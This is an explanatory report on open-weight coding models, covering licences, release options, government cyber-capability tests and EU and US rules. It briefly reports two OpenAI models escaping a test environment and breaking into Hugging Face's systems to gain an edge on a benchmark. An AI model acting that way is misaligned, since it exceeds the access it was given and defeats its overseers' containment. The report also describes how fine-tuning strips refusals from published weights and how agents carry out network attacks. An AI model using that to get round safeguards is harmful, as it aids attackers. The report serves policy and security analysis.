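A licence can prohibit uses that the law allows. A defence contractor can legally write software for a weapons system, but Meta's policy for Muse Spark Open bans military uses. The contractor's lawyers would probably tell it to choose another model. This would keep Meta's model out of the project, but the project could still go ahead if a permissively licensed model was good enough.

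Restrictions also give hosting platforms a clearer reason to remove a model. If someone uploads a derivative of StarCoder made for writing ransomware, BigCode can tell the platform that the upload breaks the licence. Chae and colleagues want platforms to remove or delist models that people repeatedly misuse. A platform can do this with an Apache-licensed model too, under its own rules, because Apache 2.0 doesn't oblige anyone to host a file.

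Requiring redistributors to pass on a licence's restrictions can warn people who never saw the original model card, although uploaders often replace restrictive licences with permissive ones. Restrictions may also influence behaviour without any legal threat. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even if no court would enforce it. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) raises the question of whether the BigScience licence was meant more to express ethical concern than to pursue unethical users, since its terms could have done more to help pursue them. A statement of principle can still be worthwhile, but it has most effect on people who were unlikely to write ransomware anyway.

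### The cost to security research and open source

Security researchers often need to do what use restrictions forbid. Llama 3.2's terms ban intentionally circumventing its safety measures, and Henderson and Lemley note that the ban has no exception for good-faith research. A researcher who wants to measure how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals has to remove them. A university's lawyers might stop the study because of the ban, which a criminal would ignore. Under Apache 2.0, the researcher doesn't need permission.

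A ban on generating malware also causes problems for people who defend computer systems. An antivirus company may want new malware samples to test its detector, and a client may hire a security firm to attack its network. Careful wording can reduce the conflict, for example by banning only attacks on systems whose owners haven't consented. But researchers still have to trust the developer's interpretation. Midjourney, an image-generation company, once warned in its terms that it would "come find" users whose copyright infringement cost it money. It removed the warning after researchers testing for copyright problems complained that it would deter them.

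The open-source objection to RAILs is broader, because the Open Source Definition rules out any ban on particular uses, even a sensible one. RAILs also conflict with the GPL, which doesn't let distributors add restrictions. A programmer who combined a RAIL model and GPL code in a single work might have no lawful way to distribute it.

Restricting use through a licence also raises the question of who should decide which uses are acceptable. A legislature has to ban a use publicly, and voters can replace its members, whereas a company can write its policy alone. Chae and colleagues report an earlier argument that private restrictions are justifiable only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on ransomware easily meets these conditions. The ban in some RAILs on giving medical advice or interpreting medical results is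 harder to defend, because it could cover a useful tool that doctors supervise.

Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence with an acceptable-use policy attached as an exhibit. This would remove the conflict between licence and policy that exists with gpt-oss. But the revised licence would no longer be open source, and the developer would still have to find the people who broke it. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly, because a law also applies to people who never agreed to a licence.

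### Four ways to release the same model

Suppose a company has trained a coding model that is good at finding security flaws. It could publish the weights under Apache 2.0 or under a licence that bans malicious hacking. It could offer a gated download, for which people must apply with their name and employer, accept the ban and promise not to share the files. Or it could keep the weights private and sell access through its own service.

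| Release | Whom can the company refuse? | Can it monitor use? | Can it cut a user off? | Can it update the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Nobody | No | No | Only for users who choose to download the new version |
| Use-restricted licence | Malicious hackers, but only on paper | No | It can end the permission, but the copy still works | Only for users who choose to download the new version |
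| Gated download | Any applicant, but not someone with a leaked copy | No, but it knows who applied | It can block new downloads and end the permission, but existing copies still work | It can notify approved users, but can't make them switch |
| Hosted access only | Any customer | Yes | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once |

Apache 2.0 and the use-restricted licence differ only in their legal terms, so a ransomware gang can download the files and use them in the same way under either. Under the restricted licence, a bank's lawyers would have to check whether its security team's work counted as malicious hacking. The company that released the model would also have a possible claim against a business that broke the ban on such hacking, which it wouldn't have under Apache 2.0.

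The gate lets the company turn down suspicious applicants and keep a list of everyone it approved, but it works only if the licence also restricts sharing. If the model is under Apache 2.0, the first approved user could lawfully publish the weights for everyone else. A promise not to share makes publishing them a breach of contract but no harder technically, and after one leak anyone can get the weights without approval. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked soon after the company began giving them to approved applicants.

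A developer's ability to monitor use, cut off users and update a model depends on where the weights are, even if the licence reserves those powers. In the RAIL that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the developer reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but it had no way to switch off a copy on someone's own computer.

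An inference provider can close a customer's account regardless of the weights' licence. The customer can then run the model on a private machine the same day if the weights are public, but if only the developer has them, the customer has to find another way into the service or use a different model.

Hosted access has weaknesses too. To detect misuse, a company has to examine prompts that may contain its customers' confidential code. It can also mistake a harmful request for ordinary security work. Banned users can return under other names, and Anthropic's accusation that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts suggests this can happen on a large scale.

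The power to cut off access can also harm legitimate users. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two of its hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. TechSpot reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone while it worked out how to comply. Legion, a Californian start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the government, saying that every day without Fable 5 damaged its ability to survive. Legion's product would have kept working if it had been built on open weights running on the company's own machines.

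## What have tests and real cases shown about misuse of open-weight coding models?

In simulations, the best open-weight models can now break into small company networks without human help. They reach each new level of hacking ability roughly four to seven months after closed models do. Real attackers also use open-weight models, but in the best-documented cases the attackers achieved little or also used tools from a closed-model developer, so these cases don't show how much harm comes from publishing weights.

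### Why coding skill carries over to hacking

A programmer fixing a security flaw and a hacker exploiting it both start by reading the code and finding an input that it handles wrongly. The Django bug in SWE-bench, for example, let usernames that ended in a line break pass the username check. To fix the bug, a model has to work out which names get past the check, and an attacker would need to know the same thing.

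The harness carries over as well, since an attacker can give the same coding agent different tools and a different goal.

Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that training a model on general coding also improves its hacking ability. The company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training, but the model still beat its predecessor on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

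The hardest attacks require more than coding skill. Kimi K3 came within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, but scored less than half as much as the leading US models at writing exploits. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to make software do something its owner didn't intend. Writing one for a modern web browser takes specialised knowledge that few ordinary programming tasks require.

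Moonshot can't recall weights it has published, so reducing K3.1 Pro's hacking ability in October 2026 had no effect on the copies of K3 that people had been downloading since July. People who have the weights can also train away a model's safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the risk of misuse from releasing open-weight models as "persistent and irreversible".

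### Kimi K3 in July 2026

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 after its launch but before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from an exploit-writing test and a simulated attack on a company.

The exploit test, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model starts with a known flaw, so the benchmark measures whether it can exploit flaws rather than find them. The model earns credit in stages, from making the faulty code run to taking full control of what the target does. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading US models averaged 76.2%.

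The final stage matters most because it lets an attacker run any code on the target. K3 didn't reach it for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models reached it for 20 on average, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The simulated attack takes place on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a practice network of vulnerable machines) that imitates a company with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

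K3's one success shows that it can attack a small, poorly defended network by itself once someone has given it a way in. A real company might have stopped the attack. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers planted a route through it.

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards that the public versions of the US models have. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities, which can differ a lot from how much help each would give a malicious customer. K3's hosting setup also limited the testers to a small selection of tests, so their overall estimate of its hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

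### How long defenders have to prepare

The joint test measured how far K3 trailed the best models of the same month, while AISI's lag estimate, also from July, is the time open-weight models take to match older closed ones.

AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, analysing compiled programs and cryptography, with five attempts at each task. The easiest tasks are suited to someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, and the hardest usually require a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier.

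These two comparisons give the range of four to seven months. In similar tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

The seven-month figure is less certain because AISI has fewer cyber ranges than short tasks. It is also hard to know why a model gets stuck on a range. GLM-5.2 tended to stall at step 11, either because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep to a long plan. If planning was the problem, a better harness might get it further without any change to the weights.

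During the lag, organisations with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find and fix their own weaknesses. Large organisations can take months to update all their systems, so after a four-month lag some will still be exposed when an equally capable model becomes available to download.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to attack with. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one Claude run. The low price would help someone trying simple attacks on thousands of targets more than someone attacking a single well-defended network, where repeating an attack is pointless if the model always gets stuck in the same place.

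### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI's July estimate did not settle whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that K3.1 Pro has reached the level of one of the best closed models of June.

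*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes three new ranges on which AISI compared the two models, all with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Doing Life imitates a small company that follows basic security guidance and runs antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the company's network. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network without a password and can reach only a vulnerable website that the designers deliberately exposed. Zero Energy has no planted route, and a security review found no known way to break in.

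| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (23 steps) | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, reached step 20 on average | Finished 2 of 10 attempts, reached step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced (23 steps) | Finished 1 of 10 attempts | Reached step 21 in its best attempt |
| Zero Energy | Finished none of 12 attempts | Finished none of 12 attempts |

There were too few attempts to show which model is better. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so K3.1 Pro's lead of one success on each of the first two ranges could easily be luck. The failures on Zero Energy aren't conclusive either, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail 12 times in a row more than a quarter of the time.

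OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, so the best closed models in December were still well ahead of K3.1 Pro.

A successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. An attacker would also pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, each success cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on Doing Life Advanced, far less than a ransomware gang hopes to earn.

K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and Moonshot published its weights two weeks later. The lag was still within AISI's July range, but the open-weight models had become much more capable. If the lag continues, open-weight models will probably match the hacking ability of December 2026's best closed models sometime in 2027.

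Differences between the two tests help explain why K3 was far behind in July but K3.1 Pro matched a leading closed model in December. In July, the testers compared K3 with the strongest models at the time, while in December they compared K3.1 Pro with a model from June. The December test also left out exploit development, where K3 had done especially badly.

The December models had the same harness and standard hacking tools, and no internet connection. Their safeguards differed, as in July. AISI disabled those of Mythos 5 but used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot's customers get it, and K3.1 Pro still refused none of the tasks. Mythos 5 might have refused some of them with its safeguards on, so K3.1 Pro could be more useful to a criminal than a closed model of equal ability. An attacker who fine-tuned K3.1 Pro for hacking might also get better results than AISI, which tested it unmodified.

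### What developers did before release

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the worst case by fine-tuning a copy of the model to be as capable as possible at hacking and dangerous biology. The copy still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

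The study was a measurement, not a safeguard, so later fine-tuning can't undo it. Its findings could still be wrong if someone found a better training method than OpenAI's. They also apply only to gpt-oss, which is much weaker than the open-weight models of late 2026. A developer would need to repeat the study for each new model, and a model that matches Mythos 5 without modification would be less likely to pass.

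Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was going to publish the weights. According to Meta, the model showed strong safeguards in the risk categories the company measured and met its thresholds for release. The announcement includes no scores.

Safety training of this kind mostly teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. Meta's training should still reduce misuse by people who run the model unchanged, including most customers of inference providers, but it offers little protection against someone willing to fine-tune the model.

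Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking by removing cybersecurity material from its training data and reinforcement learning, while keeping general programming. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. If the scores are shares of tasks solved, K3.1 Pro failed twice as many tasks as the other version but still solved about nine-tenths as many.

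AISI tested the filtered version of K3.1 Pro, so the filtering didn't prevent it from matching Mythos 5. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro meets that standard because GPT-6 Astra is stronger. But a developer can meet it and still give attackers a much better model than any they could download before.

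### Do the safeguards survive fine-tuning?

In research so far, filtering dangerous material out of the data before a model's main training has been the most durable safeguard. A model trained only to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, and further training can bring it out, but if the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it from scratch.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), the best-known study of filtering training data, removed material related to biological threats before training language models, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. It reports that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. They also stayed safe after fine-tuning on harmless text, which weakened some of the other safeguards in the study. This matters because developers can damage a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to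 their own work.

A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), reports that undoing strict filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing measures added after the main training. Even so, it calls the protection of open-weight models "an unsolved problem". 300 million tokens is a small amount, since developers train large models on trillions. It might deter a hobbyist, but a government or a wealthy criminal group could manage it.

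These results may not apply to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI made it by training Kimi K3 further, so the filtering probably affected only that later stage. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking during its main training would still be in the weights. Moonshot's two scores also don't measure how much fine-tuning would restore the lost ability.

Filtering training data is likely to work less well for hacking than for biology. The protein study removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks on viral proteins but not on other proteins, so the researchers could separate the dangerous material fairly cleanly. But much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, which a coding model has to learn too.

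An agent can also look up facts it never learned. In one real attack from 2026, an AI agent searched GitHub for recently published exploits after its first attempt failed. Filtering might make such an agent slower or less inventive, but the agent could still look up exploits online.

### Attacks by real hackers

Researchers have published many demonstrations in which a model attacks a simulated target. In October 2026, for example, the AI security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Such tests show what an attacker could do, but there is less evidence of actual misuse.

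In one confirmed case, a Chinese-speaking hacker attacked organisations in Asia. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports the findings of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The hacker connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source harness called Hermes Agent and controlled it through the messaging app Telegram. When an early attack failed, the agent searched for other serious flaws by itself and chose the most promising ones.

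The agent then tried to exploit three flaws without help, but all three attempts failed because the targets required a login or had switched off a risky setting. Working by hand, the hacker stole data through one flaw and ran commands through another, but never fully took over an intended target. Unit 42 says AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the campaign. This is plausible for the searching, but the attacks that worked still depended on a skilled person.

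It is unclear whether the hacker ran the DeepSeek model privately or through a hosting company, which could have closed the account. The hacker had also set up models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, and had briefly tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

A more damaging campaign came to light in June 2026, when the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong holding attack scripts, activity logs and victims' source code. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers stole employee data from a Thai government system, breached an Afghan government complaints system and took administrators' login details through a payment platform. They used Claude Code and DeepSeek-v4-pro to adapt exploits, find ways past defences and make phishing pages.

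This case can't show whether the attack depended on open weights, because the attackers also used Claude Code, a tool from a closed-model company. Claude Code can run other companies' models, so they may have used it with DeepSeek's model, Claude or both.

Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports the broadest claim, which comes from the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5. The firm found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and writing malware. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, since the groups may have hired more people or received new orders. TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model the groups had used. It said DeepSeek's models were popular with Chinese hackers partly because they are easy to customise, which is an advantage of having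 the weights.

Attackers have also done serious harm with closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did most of the work with little human direction. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the group's accounts and warned the victims.

Anthropic could discover this campaign because the group's prompts passed through its servers. No developer would have similar records of an attacker who ran GLM-5.2 on a private machine. Hunt.io learned about its case from files on the attackers' servers. The known cases therefore probably understate how much attackers use open-weight models compared with closed ones.

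### Defensive uses

Defenders have also used open-weight models in real incidents. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for information to help them on a cybersecurity benchmark. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help investigate and contain the breach. The attacking models were closed, and OpenAI hadn't intended the attack.

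An open-weight model has practical advantages for investigating breaches. The logs can contain passwords and customers' data, and a company that runs the model itself doesn't have to send them to anyone. A closed model's safeguards could also mistake an investigator's request to analyse malicious code for a request to write it. And the developer of an open-weight model can't change or withdraw the company's copy during an investigation.

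Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This would matter most for organisations that can't access the strongest closed models. AISI's price figures support the argument, because a charity or a volunteer project could afford to run GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro over code that nobody has reviewed for years.

Defenders also have some advantages, because they can read their own source code and run a model on it before release, while attackers often have to work without that access. But finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it and users install the fix. Old and neglected systems are the least likely to have anyone doing this work, so a new model may help attackers exploit them sooner than it helps anyone fix them.

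There isn't enough evidence to say whether attackers or defenders gain more. Cases are few on both sides, and defenders' successes are especially hard to count because a company that fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it has no incident to report.

### What open release adds to what attackers could already do

Attackers already have ordinary hacking tools, closed-model accounts opened under false names, and older open-weight models. A new release adds risk only to the extent that it lets them do things they can't do with these.

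Much of K3.1 Pro's ability was available before Moonshot published the weights. Anyone could use the model through Moonshot's service from its launch in October 2026, and the hosted version refused nothing in AISI's tests. Publishing the weights in November also let attackers run their own copies, which Moonshot can't monitor or change.

This privacy is most useful to attackers who expect someone to look for them, such as the group that Anthropic caught. Running a model as large as Kimi K3 privately requires many expensive AI chips. State-backed groups can afford them, but many criminals would have to use an inference provider and risk losing their accounts. Smaller models such as Qwen3.8-27B run on a single workstation but are generally less capable.

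The added risk also depends on the attacker's skill. An expert mainly saves time, as the hacker in the Unit 42 case did. Someone with little training could gain much more from a model that carries out a whole attack alone. K3.1 Pro did this in 4 of 20 attempts on the two Doing Life ranges, although a real company might have noticed the attack and responded.

The licence makes hardly any difference to these attackers. It matters far more whether the model is more capable than those they can already download. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average and K3 reached step 17 a month later, so K3's release gave attackers a more capable model than they had before. Another model at GLM-5.2's level would have added little, even under the most permissive licence, because attackers could have kept using GLM-5.2.

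## What can regulators still require once weights are public?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, regulators can still require it to document the model, report incidents it learns of and test its next model. They can also impose duties on companies that host, sell or use the model, but they can't recall copies that have already been downloaded. The licence has a direct legal effect mainly in the EU, where a free and open-source licence exempts developers of smaller models from some paperwork. In the United States, the main rules and proposals depend instead on factors such as computing power, revenue or the developer's nationality.

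### What an open-source licence changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it generates language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. This definition should cover nearly all current coding models, because the Commission treats code as text and the threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset.

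The Act puts duties on a model's "provider", which usually means its developer and not an inference provider. The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their products;
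- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A free and open-source licence removes this duty and the first two, so Alibaba could release a small Apache 2.0 model without appointing one.

The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because published weights reveal little about the training data. Under the policy, developers must find and respect opt-outs, which EU law lets copyright owners use to keep their work out of data mining. The summary is far less detailed than the data description the Open Source Initiative asks for, and is not enough to rebuild a model.

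The developer also has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The usage information must cover the model's capabilities and limitations, and whatever a company needs to integrate it. A developer who uploaded a large model with a one-line model card would therefore not qualify, even under Apache 2.0.

### Why the exemption ends for the most capable models

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU that is specific to the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

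Providers of these models have all the ordinary duties and several more. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists adversarial testing, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against theft and misuse.

The exemption rests on the idea that an open release is already transparent and helps research. Transparency can replace some documentation, but publishing a model's weights doesn't test whether the model can break into a company's network. One of the Act's recitals also supports early notice about open-source models because measures to comply with the law may be harder to carry out after release.

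A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Since developers plan their computing in advance, the notification can come before training ends, while the weights are still private. The developer may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as grounds for leaving the category. This rule makes sense for open-weight models because users can train the safeguards away.

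The duty to protect weights from theft serves little purpose once anyone can download them. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, asks for this protection only until the developer publishes or deletes the weights.

### Which licence terms disqualify a model

To qualify, a licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission gives four examples of terms that would fail:

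- limits to non-commercial or research use;
- bans on redistribution;
- restrictions that start above a certain number of users;
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

MiniMax M2.7 fails because of the first, and Meta's old Llama licence because of the third. A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model, for example by making it free for academic use but charging for commercial use. It can still sell optional support or hosted access, as long as the free version remains fully usable.

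The Commission's test, unlike the Open Source Definition, allows use restrictions that are proportionate, objective and aimed at significant risks. A licence that bans ransomware could therefore count as "free and open-source" under the AI Act, even though the Open Source Initiative would not approve it. The Commission also allows developers to verify users' identities for security, provided they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

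These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But they describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, so a developer that ignores them is taking a risk.

### Four models under the test

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Each active parameter takes about two operations to process a token and another four to work out how to adjust the weights.

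If all 27 billion parameters of Qwen3.8-27B are active, the 6 × N estimate gives 1.62 × 10^11 training operations per token. The model would reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold after about 62 trillion tokens. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, the amount it reported for Qwen3 in 2025, the total would be 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half the threshold.

The same calculation for three larger models gives surprisingly similar results for two of them, because only active parameters count.

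| Model | Licence | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Does the licence qualify? | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | 62 trillion | Yes | Exempt from documentation duties |
| GLM-5.1 | MIT | 42 trillion | Yes | Exempt only if total training stayed below the threshold |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 License | 16 trillion | No | All duties, almost certainly including those for systemic risk |
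| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | 40 trillion | No | All ordinary duties, and those for systemic risk if above the threshold |

GLM-5.1, a very large MIT-licensed model, is close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens for GLM-5, on which GLM-5.1 is based. That comes to about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers also have to count later training and the computing used to generate synthetic data, which could take the total past the threshold. Z.ai would then have the full set of duties despite the MIT licence.

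Kimi K3 probably passed the threshold easily, since Moonshot had already trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. K3's licence would disqualify it anyway, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot. K2's licence required only that very successful products display the model's name, and Moonshot could argue that this was ordinary attribution, which the Commission allows.

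Muse Spark Open doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption because of its hosting condition, regardless of how the Commission would judge Meta's ban on military uses. Meta must therefore provide documentation for the model even if training it took less than 10^25 FLOP. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption wouldn't apply to a frontier model such as the newer Muse Spark 1.3 even if Meta published its weights.

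The choice of licence changes a developer's EU duties only for models between about 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP that the Commission hasn't designated. For these models, Apache 2.0 frees the developer from preparing two sets of documents and appointing a representative. That helps a small company or a university, but it seems too little to persuade a company like Meta to give up its hosting revenue.

### When a company that fine-tunes becomes a provider

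A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a change significant if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

The accounting-software company that fine-tunes Qwen3.8-27B on its own code would use about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP to train on a billion tokens. If training the original model took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 12,000 times what the company would use.

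If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the general-purpose threshold, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Its compute is still about 200 times below that. But this fallback is much stricter, so ambitious customers can become providers more easily when a developer keeps its training details secret.

Cursor is the clearest example of a company that would exceed the Commission's threshold. It said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, Kimi K2.5, so Cursor must have used about three times as much computing as went into Kimi K2.5, or about nine times the threshold. As a provider, it would have to document its own training and summarise the data it added, but not redo Moonshot's documentation. It couldn't use the open-source exemption because it doesn't publish Composer 2's weights.

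Further training by the original developer doesn't create a new model under the guidelines. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the Commission would probably treat the two as stages of one model, and Moonshot would have to keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date for both. The two can still have different licences.

The one-third rule works poorly for modifications that remove safeguards. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on 300 million tokens, the most that *Deep Ignorance* used in its attacks, would take about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk is almost 18,000 times higher. Someone could remove a model's refusals and publish the result using far less compute than the threshold.

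The Commission could still find that such a change significantly altered the systemic risk, since the computing figure is only an indication. Requiring the original developer to plan for such changes is more practical. The Commission shifts responsibility after very large modifications because the original developer can't reasonably foresee their effects. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of small ones, which for an open-weight model means testing what happens when people fine-tune it.

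### What the EU can enforce

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, have until August 2027 to comply.

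According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), these powers apply wherever the developer is based, and refusing an information request is enough for a fine. Collecting a fine from a company with no staff or property in Europe would be harder. Withdrawing a model from the market is also less effective when its weights are public. Moonshot could delete K3 from its official page and its licensed hosts could stop selling it in Europe, but companies that had already downloaded the files would still have them.

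If a developer clearly excludes distribution and use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider instead. Apache 2.0 and MIT have no such geographic limit, and a licence that added one would no longer be open source.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. The channel for these companies could be useful for open weights, because a company that fine-tunes a model may notice a flaw that the developer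 never sees.

The office has limited capacity to check what developers tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that objects that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to verify claims about computing and test results.

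When weights are public, the AI Office or any university with enough hardware can download the model and repeat the developer's tests without asking for access. The Office can't work out from the weights how many tokens the developer trained on, so it would still need the developer's records to check a claim of 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US government has asked developers to submit some models for testing before release but has not required it. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that encourages developers to give the government early access. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licensing or approval system, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

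The order followed concern about how well Anthropic's Mythos model could find security flaws. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered", based on their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. PBS reports that some in the industry had expected a longer review, and that Trump declined to sign an earlier version because he didn't want to endanger the US lead over China.

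Officials showed companies the detailed framework on 4 August. Three people who described it to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, said it wouldn't apply to open-source or open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says the exemption is for open-weight models made by US companies. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026) adds that open-weight models might still face review later if their abilities jump.

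None of these reports mentions the licence. Muse Spark Open would apparently be exempt despite its commercial conditions, like a model under Apache 2.0. But the White House hadn't published the framework's text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so nobody outside the process can check how the framework defines an open model or whether a gated download counts.

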